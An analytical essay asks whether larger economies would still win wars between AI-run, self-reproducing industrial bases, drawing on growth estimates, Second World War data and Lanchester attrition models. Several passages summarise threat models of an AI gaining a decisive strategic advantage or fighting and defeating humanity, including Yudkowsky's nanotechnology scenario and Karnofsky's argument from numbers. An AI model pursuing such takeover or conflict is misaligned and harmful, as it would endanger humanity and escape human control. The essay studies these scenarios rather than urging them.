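# Whether the economics of human war would hold between superintelligent industrial systems

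## The question and the terms it needs

War economics is the study of how output, its conversion into arms, and losses affect who wins a war. Its best-known finding is that in long wars between industrial states, the side with the larger economy has usually had the better chance of winning. In all of those wars, people dug the coal, staffed the factories and did the fighting. An AI-run industrial base would consist of mines, power plants, factories and machines that AI directs, and it could maintain and expand itself without human labour. No such base exists yet. The question is whether the side with the larger economy would still usually have the better chance if both sides had such a base.

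Suppose that two AI-run industrial bases, A and B, are at war. A produces 300 units of output a year and B produces 100. Assume that one unit buys one fighting machine, equally good on both sides unless stated otherwise. Judging by human history, A would be the favourite in a long war, though smaller economies have sometimes won through better strategy, better intelligence or greater resolve. But no past war was fought between sides that could run without people.

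### Output, forces and growth

The *resource ratio* is one side's productive capacity divided by the other's, here 3 to 1 in A's favour. The *mobilization share* is the fraction of a side's total output that goes to war. If both sides devote 20 per cent, A builds 60 machines a year and B builds 20. B could match A's 60 by raising its share to 60 per cent, if A does not respond.

The *force ratio* is one side's fighting units divided by the other's at a given moment, and it can differ greatly from the resource ratio. If B armed early and opens the war with 100 machines against A's 50, A starts with a force ratio of 1 to 2. With both shares at 20 per cent, and ignoring losses, A needs fifteen months to catch up. A's larger economy helps it little if B can win before then.

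*Attrition* is wearing down a force by inflicting losses faster than it can replace them. If A builds 60 machines a year, B builds 20, and each side loses 40, A's force grows by 20 a year while B's shrinks by 20. B's initial force of 100 is gone in five years. Losses in a real war would be less even, because they depend on the force ratio and on how well each machine fights.

These figures assume constant output, but the output of an AI-run industrial base would grow. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double its productive capacity. National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work.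 It uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes no new technology. It estimates that the economy would double roughly every year, or closer to every two years if it gave up fossil fuels. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* forecasts similar doubling times for robots alone, at 10 to 16 months for established types if demand surged as it did in the Second World War.

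Work that allows for new technology includes far shorter times. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles weekly. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper from the late 1990s, considers manufacturing by molecular machines that could copy themselves in perhaps as little as fifteen minutes. Gubrud points out that a side that falls one generation of copying behind is outnumbered roughly two to one.

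By the same reasoning, A's threefold advantage is equivalent to a head start. Tripling takes about 1.58 doublings, so if both bases grow at the same rate, B is now as large as A was about 1.58 doubling times ago.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | B's delay behind A at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent national economies (Forethought) | about 30 years | about 48 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels (Binder) | about 2 years | about 38 months |
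| Automated economy, 2017 US methods (Binder) | about 1 year | about 19 months |
| Fast physical growth (Davidson and MacAskill) | about 1 week | about 11 days |
| Molecular replicators (Gubrud) | perhaps 15 minutes | about 24 minutes |

A ratio of 3 to 1 between human economies represents half a century of growth, but between fast-growing AI-run bases it might reflect only which one started first, at least until one of them runs short of matter or energy.

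The ratio also need not stay at 3 to 1 once the war begins. By Binder's figures, an automated economy would double about every 12 months if it reinvested all of its output and every 20 months if it reinvested half. If A put half of its output into arms and B put in none, B's base would overtake A's after about four years. By then A would have about 1,500 fighting machines and B would have none, so B's policy makes sense only if A cannot or will not attack in the meantime.

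Growth might also speed up as a base gets larger, because more output pays for more machine labour and research. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant, which makes the growth rate proportional to output. If k is set so that B starts out growing at 10 per cent a year and A at 30, A produces 750 units after two years and B 125, a ratio of 6 to 1. After three years the ratio is 21 to 1. Output under this formula soon becomes infinite, so the formula can describe growth only for a limited period. But even when both sides follow the same growth law, a lead can persist or grow, depending on the law. Forethought finds one objection fairly convincing, that the side behind can copy what the leader had to discover.

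### Technology and decisive advantage

A *technological lead* is how far one side's usable technology is ahead of the other's. One can measure it in capabilities or in time, and the two measures can change differently. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects his earlier essay, which confused the two. Suppose A has 100 secret ideas and B has 10, and B would need three years to reach A's present level. If each side learns only from its own discoveries, and discovers faster the more it knows, the gap in ideas widens while the gap in time stays at three years. If most new ideas are available to both sides, the gap in time shrinks as progress accelerates. Enemies would presumably share little on purpose, but Gubrud expects each side to try to capture and analyse the other's hardware, and every wreck on the battlefield would provide some.

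*Technological maturity* is the state in which nearly all militarily useful technology that physics allows has been developed. If A and B had both reached it, neither could hold a meaningful technological lead, and the 3 to 1 difference in output would be among the few differences left. Short of maturity, Gubrud regards exactly matched technologies as unrealistic, because one side's replicators will copy themselves faster or its weapons will work better.

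A *decisive strategic advantage* is an advantage large enough for one side to take control of the world if it chose to. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the threshold depends on the situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. A might be able to wreck B's factories and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, if B could wreck A's in return. One reader who commented on Kokotajlo's review suggested a rough upper limit on the threshold, arguing that an AI with more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone. If A and B were the whole world, A would have 75 per cent of output, well above that limit. Much of the dispute is about whether the limit is right.

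### Three assumed differences from human war

People who think about such a war usually expect it to differ from human wars in its quality of planning, its lack of morale and politics, and its technology. All three assumptions need examining.

Both sides are assumed to be near-optimal planners, meaning that their plans could hardly be improved given what they know, though they may still know little about each other. This assumption excludes the case in which one side plans better than the other, which could matter a great deal. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay about war involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the intellectual work humans do), describes two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the first would need to make up the difference. If B were the better planner, A's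 threefold output would have to offset B's better planning before it gave A any advantage.

Morale and politics limit how much of an economy a human state can turn to war, and for how long. Gubrud argues that people, more than materials or technology, set the scale of production and of military operations today. They tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, whereas a fully automated war machine would act without delay or resistance. Even if the machines behave this way, whoever commands them may still face political limits. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* observes that a defensive AI that does what its human controllers intend could not operate outside the law, because its controllers must obey the law. If A answers to a government and B answers to no one, politics would still limit A but not B.

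The technological assumption is the least settled of the three because it covers anything from better drones to self-replicating nanotechnology, meaning molecular machines that build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. But most of Gubrud's argument about runaway arms races requires only a production system that runs without people, because such a system can in principle reproduce itself, although more slowly than molecular machines could.

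### Output, technology, or the kind of conflict

If past wars are a guide, A would win. *Book review rise and fall of the great powers* recounts how the historian Paul Kennedy compared the "productive balances" of the two sides in the Crimean War and the First World War. The side with the greater productive capacity won both. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and that a two-year head start means four times the production. That last figure assumes fixed technology, an assumption Binder expects to fail within a few doublings. So by Binder's account, the case that greater output wins is strongest in the early years of an automated economy.

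The opposite view is that the 300 and the 100 hardly matter, because one sufficiently advanced weapon would settle the war before either total could affect the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, uses nanotechnology as the standard example. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* puts the cost of developing it at a few hundred dollars for a mind that already knows how. B could afford that as easily as A, so A's threefold advantage wouldn't help it. But this view requires one side to have a large lead. Gubrud accepts that a nation far enough ahead could disarm every rival, but he thinks it implausible that any nation will ever be that far ahead.

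The two answers often lead to the same prediction. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leader in AI to gain both new classes of weapon and the capacity to "dominate in pure materiel". If A leads in both technology and output, A is the expected winner under either answer. The predictions differ when B has a third of the output but better technology.

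*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* takes the intermediate position that the result depends on the kind of conflict. It classifies forms of fighting by whether they reward intelligence or material, whether they favour attack or defence, and how many resources they take to start. A would prefer a form that rewards material, while B would prefer one that rewards intelligence. The essay predicts that B will get the form it prefers, because the attacker chooses where to fight. If even one form of war favours the more intelligent side, that side will attack there and use its gains to win elsewhere.

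One reader of the essay objected that, by this logic, Russia should have found a way to crush Ukraine, but it did not. The essay replies that most wars aim at conquest and stop short of annihilation, though it admits uncertainty. The objection seems strong. An advantage in one theatre may stay there, as when German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War without winning it. Choosing the front helps B only if victory there spreads to the rest of the war before A's factories affect the fighting. Location could also affect the result. In a discussion under *Space colonization and scientific discovery*, one participant guessed that an AI on Earth would at first have an advantage over one in space, since it could wreck large structures with few resources, until the far greater energy available in space began to matter.

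### War between AIs and war against people

Much of the writing on this subject concerns a different war, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) fights humanity. *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titles its discussion of that war "We'd Lose". *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* notes that the usual analysis of attack and defence matters less there, because the AI would probably have a large technological advantage. In that war only one side has the three assumed differences, whereas A and B both have them, so they may partly cancel out.

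Weapons that work against humans do not always work against automated powers either. In Yudkowsky's scenario, microscopic machines enter human bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. Gubrud considers a similar device, a self-copying germ that kills people with particular DNA, and dismisses it for war between automated powers because it is useless against an enemy who "doesn't depend on people to run his war machine". Arguments from production apply more readily to both kinds of war. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky contends that AIs no more capable than humans would still be dangerous if they came to outnumber humanity and command more resources, which is the case for A over B with humanity in B's place.

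In some wars, both sides would have an AI but only one would have people to protect. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer, discusses this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of rapid AI progress. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can by then fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against engineered disease. The argument holds only if the second AI is close behind the first. Protecting people also takes resources that a base without people could use to fight. If B has a population to shelter, part of its 100 units must go to air filters and medicine, so the ratio of units available for fighting is worse for B than 3 to 1.

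## Economic size as a predictor of victory in human wars

The Second World War is the best-documented case of the larger economies winning a long war. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the great powers on each side by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The totals below are in billions of dollars at 1990 prices.

| Year | Allied GDP | Axis GDP | Allies to Axis | Soviet Union to Germany |
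|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,629 | 686 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 1,721 | 747 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 1,757 | 835 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 2,342 | 466 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

These are roughly the coalitions of 1942, so the early rows include the United States and the Soviet Union among the Allies before either was at war with Germany. The Allies already fighting were in a much weaker economic position than those rows show. In early 1941 Britain had a GDP of 344 billion, excluding its empire, while Germany, Austria and Italy had a combined GDP of 585 billion, and Germany was also drawing on occupied France.

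From 1942 the ratio moved in the Allies' favour, mainly because American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944. But Allied victories caused part of the later rise. Italy left the Axis in 1943, and its output counts on the Allied side from 1944. If Italy had stayed in the Axis and kept its output at the 1943 level, the ratio for 1944 would have been about 2.5. The 5.0 for 1945 mostly reflects the collapse of Germany and Japan. The ratios of 2.0 to 2.3 for 1941 to 1943 best represent the Allies' advantage while the outcome was still uncertain, and they are somewhat lower than A's 3 to 1 over B.

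In weapons the Allied lead was larger than in output. Harrison's totals for 1942 to 1944 are as follows.

| Weapon | Allies | Axis | Ratio | Ratio on the eastern front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 22.7 million | 8.5 million | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Machine guns | 4.2 million | 1.3 million | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Artillery guns | 1.2 million | 395,000 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Tanks | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
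| Combat aircraft | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Major warships | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 | not given |

The eastern front fits poorly with the simple lesson that the larger economy wins. Soviet GDP was only 70 to 80 per cent of Germany's in these years, yet the Soviet Union built 77,500 tanks to Germany's 35,200 and 84,800 combat aircraft to its 65,000. The last column favours the Soviet side even more because Harrison assigns a third of German weapons to other fronts. The larger coalition won the war, but on its most closely fought front a smaller economy beat a larger one, with help from richer allies and by being better at turning output into arms.

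Counting only one kind of weapon can also mislead. In the First World War, Germany and Austria-Hungary built 82,400 field guns against 59,900 for the four main Allies, but lost. The Allies led in aircraft by 2.6 to 1, in machine guns by about 2 to 1 and in soldiers by 1.6 to 1.

### Why output told only after the early Axis victories

Germany and Japan conquered huge territories while their enemies had more of nearly everything. Harrison explains this by dividing the war into two periods. In the first, until the end of 1941 or some months into 1942 depending on the theatre, military factors counted for more than economic ones. The Axis had surprise, speed, better generalship and more effective armies. Its leaders relied on these deliberately, regarding fighting quality as a substitute for the factories they lacked and conquest as a way to acquire more.

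In the second period the fighting became a war of attrition, in which output and population mattered more than fighting quality. The Allies could take risks, recover from mistakes and replace their losses, and they built up forces that the Axis could not match in number.

In Harrison's account, the first period, when the Axis was winning, ended largely because of military failures rather than economic causes. Axis planners had not expected London, Moscow and Washington to be so determined to resist, or Allied forces to be able to put off defeat until their countries' resources came to bear. Output decided the war, but only because the war lasted long enough, partly for reasons that had little to do with output.

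Quality still mattered even then. Harrison judges that with equal numbers, German and Japanese forces could have kept winning throughout the war. The British and Americans made up for this by outproducing them at least 3 to 1 in every main class of ground and air weapon on their fronts. The Soviet Union managed with a smaller margin because the Red Army fought better. The numerical advantage needed to win therefore differed between two fronts of the same war, depending on how effectively each unit fought.

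Conquest also gained the Axis less than its planners hoped, and a captured economy cannot simply be added to the captor's total. Incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered. If every territory had kept producing at its pre-war level, the conquests made by 1942 would have cut the Allied advantage in GDP to 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of national output from France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe. France alone supplied Germany with as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union did.

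### Tests on many disputes

Two world wars are a very small sample. Political scientists have a much larger sample of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes never become wars.

The usual measure of national strength in this research is the Composite Indicator of National Capability. It combines a country's shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population (*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook). The capability ratio compares two countries' scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes.

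They then built a better measure from the same data by combining the predictions of a set of machine-learning models, which could weight each of the six components however best fitted the record. The resulting score is the estimated probability that one country would win a dispute with the other, and it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio does.

The old index is weak because it gives all six components equal weight. A country with 6 per cent of the world's people, city-dwellers and soldiers, but almost no industry, energy or military budget, scores 3 per cent, the same as a country with 3 per cent of each component.

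Carroll and Kenkel's better score uses only material strength, so their result does not show that material strength is irrelevant. But the old ratio was a very weak predictor to improve on. If it removed 1 per cent of the error in a blind guess, a score ten times as good would remove 10 per cent and leave 90 per cent.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the choice of measure matters. *The Balance of Power and War* points out that the measures are strongly correlated, so switching between them is unlikely to change results much. Carroll and Kenkel replaced the capability ratio with their own score in 18 published analyses and usually got a better fit, including on data not used to fit the models. In another replication, using the new score reversed a finding about when conflict is most likely, which suggests that a measure can be adequate for one purpose but not for another.

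### Gross resources, net resources and skill

In the 2018 article *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley proposes a different correction, measuring net resources instead of gross resources. Gross resources are everything a country has, and net resources are what remains after it has fed, policed and protected its people. A poor country with a huge population can have a large GDP and little to spare for war. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head. In tests on wars and disputes involving great powers over about two centuries, this product predicted outcomes more accurately than gross measures did.

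Beckley's measure fits Harrison's figures for China and Japan but not those for the Soviet Union and Germany. In 1938 China's GDP exceeded that of Japan and its colonies by roughly 1.4 to 1, but its population was 3.1 times as large, so its GDP per head was about 0.45 of the Japanese figure. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.6 to 1 against China, whose economy disintegrated under Japanese attack. The Soviet Union and Germany had about the same GDP in 1938, but Soviet GDP per head was about 40 per cent of the German level. The measure therefore makes Germany the stronger by more than 2 to 1, yet Germany lost. Harrison treats the Soviet Union as an exception among poor countries, which tended to collapse under massive attack because their farms and trade could not sustain a war economy. Soviet size, coercion, central control of food and Allied aid kept the economy from collapsing.

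Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) raised a more basic challenge, arguing that numbers and technology explain modern battles only if one also knows how each side uses its forces. Modern firepower destroys troops who advance in the open or bunch together. Armies that survive it disperse, use cover, move in small units while other weapons force the enemy to take cover, and defend in depth with reserves. Biddle calls this the modern system. It is hard to learn, and many armies that could afford the weapons never mastered it.

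Biddle combined statistical tests on wars and battles with simulations and close study of three operations: the German offensive of March 1918, the British attack near Caen in July 1944, and the 1991 Gulf War. He chose the first two as hard cases for theories based on numbers and technology. In 1918 the Germans broke through without the large material superiority that such theories require. In 1944 the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through their deep defence.

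Biddle and Harrison disagree less than they seem to. Biddle's evidence comes largely from single operations, while Harrison's comes from six years of war, in which the Allies could lose a battle and replace their losses. In Biddle's account, extra troops and equipment do little for a force that fights badly, but they matter more when both sides have mastered the modern system.

### Why small disputes are harder to predict

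In the world wars the great powers fought for survival or for control of whole continents, and most of them eventually committed a large part of their output. In a dispute over a fishing ground or a strip of border, each side commits only a fraction. Suppose A and B quarrel over an island worth 2 units a year. A might sensibly send only 1 unit's worth of ships, while B, which cares more, sends 3. B then has three times A's force at the island, although A still has three times B's resources. A prediction based on total output would be wrong here, even though A would win a full war if it chose to fight one.

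Selection further distorts the record because countries do not pick their wars at random. If both sides could foresee the result, they would usually do better to settle on terms that reflect it and avoid the losses of fighting. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if war requires uncertainty, researchers may learn to identify crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars.

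Gartzke's argument is about the outbreak of war, but a similar one applies to who wins. In each of 100 hypothetical disputes, one side has three times the output of the other. In 80 of them, the smaller side has nothing to make up the difference, so it gives way without fighting. In the other 20, it has a better army or a strong ally, so it fights, and it wins 10 of the 20 wars. A researcher who looked only at the wars would conclude that economic size doesn't predict victory, even though the larger side got what it wanted in 90 of the 100 disputes.

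It is uncertain how strong this selection is in practice. *The Balance of Power and War* analyses confrontations between 1816 and 2014 and finds that pairs of countries with a greater imbalance of power fight less often, as selection would imply, but that a country becomes more likely to start a confrontation as its relative power grows. Both effects are very small. The paper estimates that a country with a 3 to 1 advantage has only about 10 per cent higher odds of starting a confrontation than one with an equal opponent. Selection is therefore probably one reason for the poor predictions, but the analysis gives no reason to think it explains most of them.

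### What economic size leaves unexplained

Apart from luck, including weather and disease, six factors stand between economic size and victory: skill, will, politics, allies, geography and technology.

Skill, which includes planning, command and training, accounts for much of the Axis success before 1942 and is central to Biddle's theory. But skill depends partly on economic development, so it is not a wholly separate explanation from economic size. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) describes an earlier study in which Beckley found that democracy, Western culture and similar factors lose their power to explain military strength in comparisons of countries with the same GDP per head. Richer countries tend to have better technology, infrastructure and education, which may give them better armies.

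Will, which is easily confused with politics, is the readiness of soldiers and civilians to go on fighting at a given cost, as the British and Soviets did after the defeats of 1940 and 1941. Politics concerns what leaders try to achieve and how much they may spend on it. The United States had by far the largest economy of the great powers in 1940, but spent only 2 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. Both factors contributed to the American defeat in Vietnam. Beckley treats that war as the exception that proves the rule, which is generous given the richer side's enormous material advantage. It is better treated as an example of how a rich country can leave a war it could afford to continue.

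New allies can quickly change the ratio of resources between two sides. Before the Second World War, the great powers of the Anglo-French alliance had only about 70 per cent of the GDP of Germany, Italy and Japan, excluding colonies. The entry of the Soviet Union and the United States gave the Allies twice the output of the Axis. Combined output can still overstate a coalition's strength, because a partner may hold back in the hope that others will do the fighting. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarizes work by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who model how hard each partner tries. Harrison finds a large difference in cooperation between the two sides of the Second World War. The United States shared equipment and supplies with Britain and the Soviet Union, which provided bases and did most of the fighting. Germany, Italy and Japan each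 relied largely on their own conquests.

Geography affects how much of a country's economy an enemy can reach and what the country can buy abroad. China survived in part because it was too large for Japan to occupy completely. Allied control of the seas confined Germany and Italy to overland trade with neutral neighbours, whose combined GDP was little more than half that of the neutral countries trading with the Allies. The mountains of Italy and the terrain of Okinawa also delayed the Allied advance long after the defenders were hopelessly outmatched in material resources.

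Technology mattered less in the Second World War than one might expect, because no lead lasted. In 1941 the Germans met Soviet tanks that were better than their own, and by 1943 they had built tanks that were better than the Soviet models. The lead in fighter aircraft also changed hands. Most of the great powers, even poor ones such as the Soviet Union, made some excellent weapons. The atomic bomb was a fundamentally different kind of weapon, but the Allies had to plan on winning by numbers until it worked. The war is therefore good evidence about opponents whose technology differs by a year or two, but it provides hardly any evidence about opponents a generation apart.

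### If AI removed some of the noise

If both sides planned near-optimally, they would differ little in skill. Machines without morale would not differ in will, and a base with no voters might be free of many political limits. Beckley's distinction would also matter less, because a base without people has no population to feed, though it would still have to spend part of its output on maintenance. If these factors make economic size a poor predictor of victory, the resource ratio should predict the winner better between AI-run industrial bases than it has between human states.

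A simple model gives an idea of how much better. Let q be the combined effect of the six factors on A's strength relative to B's. When they favour neither side, q is 1. When q is 1/3, they exactly cancel A's advantage in output, so A wins if 3q is greater than 1. Suppose that the natural logarithm of q varies from war to war along a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s. A's chance of winning is then

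P = Φ(ln 3 / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If s is 1, A wins 86 per cent of the time. Now let the six factors vary independently and contribute equally to the variance, s². Removing skill, will and politics halves the variance and reduces s to 0.71, and A's chance rises to 94 per cent. These values of s are illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

In the same model, the prediction could fail if AI removes those three factors but also lets technology vary far more than it did among the powers of 1942. If technology has a standard deviation of 2 on the same scale, one side's technology multiplies its relative strength by more than seven in about a third of wars, and A's chance of winning drops to 70 per cent, below where it began. A similar difficulty arises in Biddle's theory, because equal skill makes both numbers and equipment count for more,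 and so helps A only if B's equipment is not much better.

Statistical tests can compare human wars between equally skilled sides with wars between unequally skilled ones, but they cannot observe a war in which neither side used people. Output and victory might be linked differently in such a war, and no choice of s can answer this objection. On Harrison's account, part of the Allies' advantage was that they could absorb mistakes. Near-optimal planners would make fewer mistakes, so this benefit of size would shrink along with the noise. The balance between human economies also changed slowly. From 1938 to 1943 the Allied ratio moved only between 2.0 and 2.4, and both sides could plan on roughly the same balance from one year to the next. Industrial bases that double every year would double five times in that period, and the ratio between them could change far more.

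## The equations of attrition and what they assume about the fighters

Attrition models calculate how two forces wear each other down, given how many fighters each side has and how fast each fighter destroys enemies. The best known are the equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914 to show why concentrating a force is an advantage on a modern battlefield. There has been no war between machines, but the equations can be applied to one if their assumptions hold for machines.

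### The square law

Let A and B now stand for the number of fighting machines each side has left. One of A's machines destroys a of B's machines per day, and one of B's destroys b of A's. Every machine can aim at any enemy machine, and it turns to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemy machines are firing:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

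MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows how to find the winner without following the battle day by day. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dA/dB = bB / aA, so aA dA = bB dB

Integrating both sides, and doubling, gives

aA² − bB² = constant

This quantity stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, only B can run out of machines. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its per-unit effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra machine adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target.

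Suppose A sends 300 machines and B sends 100, all equally good. Counting in hundreds, the constant is 9 − 1 = 8, so when B has none left, A has √8 hundred, or about 283. A loses about 17 machines and destroys 100. For B to match A, b × 1² must equal a × 3², so B's machines must be nine times as effective as A's. Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, add that at exactly nine times the armies wipe each other out, so B needs slightly more than that to win.

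The battle is also short. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, give the full solution for each side's numbers over time. If each machine can destroy one enemy a month, B loses its last machine after about ten days. They also point out that the equations fail past that moment, when B's numbers turn negative and A's start to grow, so whoever uses the model must decide when the fighting stops.

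### The linear law

Extra numbers help less when nobody can aim. Suppose each side shells an area where it knows the enemy is but can't see individual machines. A shell is more likely to hit something if the area holds more targets, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one by the other now gives dA/dB = b/a, and integrating gives

aA − bB = constant

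If A has 3 hundred machines and B has 1 hundred equally effective ones, the constant is 2. A still wins but keeps only 2 hundred, and B would need machines only three times as effective to match A. In this version, a and b also depend on how widely the targets are spread, so a side can reduce its losses by dispersing.

The same result follows if fighters can meet only in single combat. Each side then has the same number fighting at any moment, however many are waiting, so the losses stay in a fixed proportion.

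The choice of law matters most when B's machines are between three and nine times as effective as A's. If they are five times as effective, A wins under the square law with 200 machines left, but B wins under the linear law with 40 left. MacKay suggests that a small, technologically superior force might at first fight under something closer to the linear law, even with aimed fire, because it has targets everywhere while the larger force can't use all its numbers at once. This advantage fades as the larger force thins out, and the smaller one may still lose.

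### Divided and hidden forces

A can lose its advantage in numbers by sending its machines in waves. Suppose A has 300 machines and B has 100. If A sends three waves of 100, and B destroys each wave before the next arrives, A's fighting strength under the square law falls to a third, and B can match it with machines three times as effective as A's. If A sends nine equal waves, B can match it with machines no better than A's. In MacKay's example, the larger force has twice the numbers and the smaller has three times the effectiveness. The larger force wins if it fights all at once. If it fights in two halves, one after the other, it loses, and the smaller force survives with nearly 60 per cent of its original numbers.

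Hiding also helps the smaller side. Panchev and Vitanov describe an ambush in which the hidden force aims its fire and the other side shoots blindly into the area. Let B be hidden and A exposed:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aAB

The constant is now aA² − 2bB. A's fire destroys fewer machines as B's numbers fall, because more of it hits empty ground. If A has 300 machines and B has 100, B wins if hiding cuts the initial hit rate of each of A's machines to less than 2/9 of the rate for each of B's. If A could aim, B would win only if A's rate were below 1/9 of B's.

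### What the battle records support

The best data come from the battle of Kursk in July 1943 and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, for which researchers compiled daily strengths and losses on both sides. Analysts fit a general equation in which a side's daily losses are proportional to

(enemy numbers)^p × (own numbers)^q

The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. A third, the logarithmic law, which Lanchester did not propose, has p = 0 and q = 1, so a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. This seems odd at first, because the enemy inflicts those losses.

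*Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) compares several fits. The table gives their exponents and R², the share of the day-to-day variation in losses that each fit accounts for. The last column shows how effective B would have to be, relative to A, for both to lose the same fraction of their forces each day when A outnumbers B 3 to 1. This is 3 raised to the power 1 + p − q.

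| Data and method | p | q | R² | Effectiveness B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, allowing for who attacks | 1.0 | 1.0 | not given | 3 |
| Ardennes, not allowing for it | 1.3 | 0.7 | not given | 5.8 |
| Kursk, all units, grid search | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Kursk, all units, regression | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0.11 | 42 |
| Kursk, fighting units only, grid search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 11 |
| Kursk, fighting units only, regression | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.55 | 0.9 |

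Planners could not use these exponents to predict another battle, because estimates for the same battle range from 0.4 to 42, depending on the analyst's choice of units and method of fitting the curve. An exponent below 1 would mean that A's greater numbers were a handicap.

Dinges gets better fits by counting only the units that were fighting on a given day. With these counts, the exponents fixed at each law's values and the weapon weights chosen for the best fit, R² is 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. The linear law fits better than the regression in the table because the regression minimizes errors in the logarithms of losses, not in the losses themselves. But the comparison uses only 14 days of one battle, including the exceptional losses in the tank battle at Prokhorovka.

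Adding up different weapons is also difficult. A common scheme counts a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. MacKay objects to weighting numbers by fighting power, since the main point of Lanchester's model is that numbers and effectiveness count differently. For a mixed force, the model requires the total number of units and their average effectiveness. Dinges's best fit gives every soldier and weapon a weight of 1. Soldiers at Kursk outnumbered tanks by hundreds to one, so the tanks barely affect this fit.

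Studies of the Ardennes campaign disagree in a similar way. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used ten days of the fighting and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties and rejected both the linear and square laws. Dinges reads Fricker's result as logarithmic. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain that such studies disagree because many combinations of exponents fit about equally well, and none fits particularly well.

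Dividing the Battle of Kursk into phases greatly improves the fit of Lanchester's laws but gives them little support. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that when analysts split the battle into four phases, such as attack on prepared defences and withdrawal, all three laws reached an R² of about 0.8. A model that used only the average losses in each phase reached about the same R², so daily force numbers add almost nothing once the kind of fighting is known.

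Pincombe and colleagues also found that the tonnage of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers correlated strongly, at 0.89, with Soviet losses. The linear law would predict this if tonnage stood for the number of shooters. But from the fourth day on, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting.

One explanation for the odd logarithmic pattern is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses. Troop numbers would then depend on expected losses instead of causing losses. Pincombe and colleagues doubt this explanation because it could imitate the logarithmic law only if one of the other two laws were actually at work, and they find no sign of either. However, their test relies on daily troop totals, which their own ammunition data show are a poor measure of how many people were shooting.

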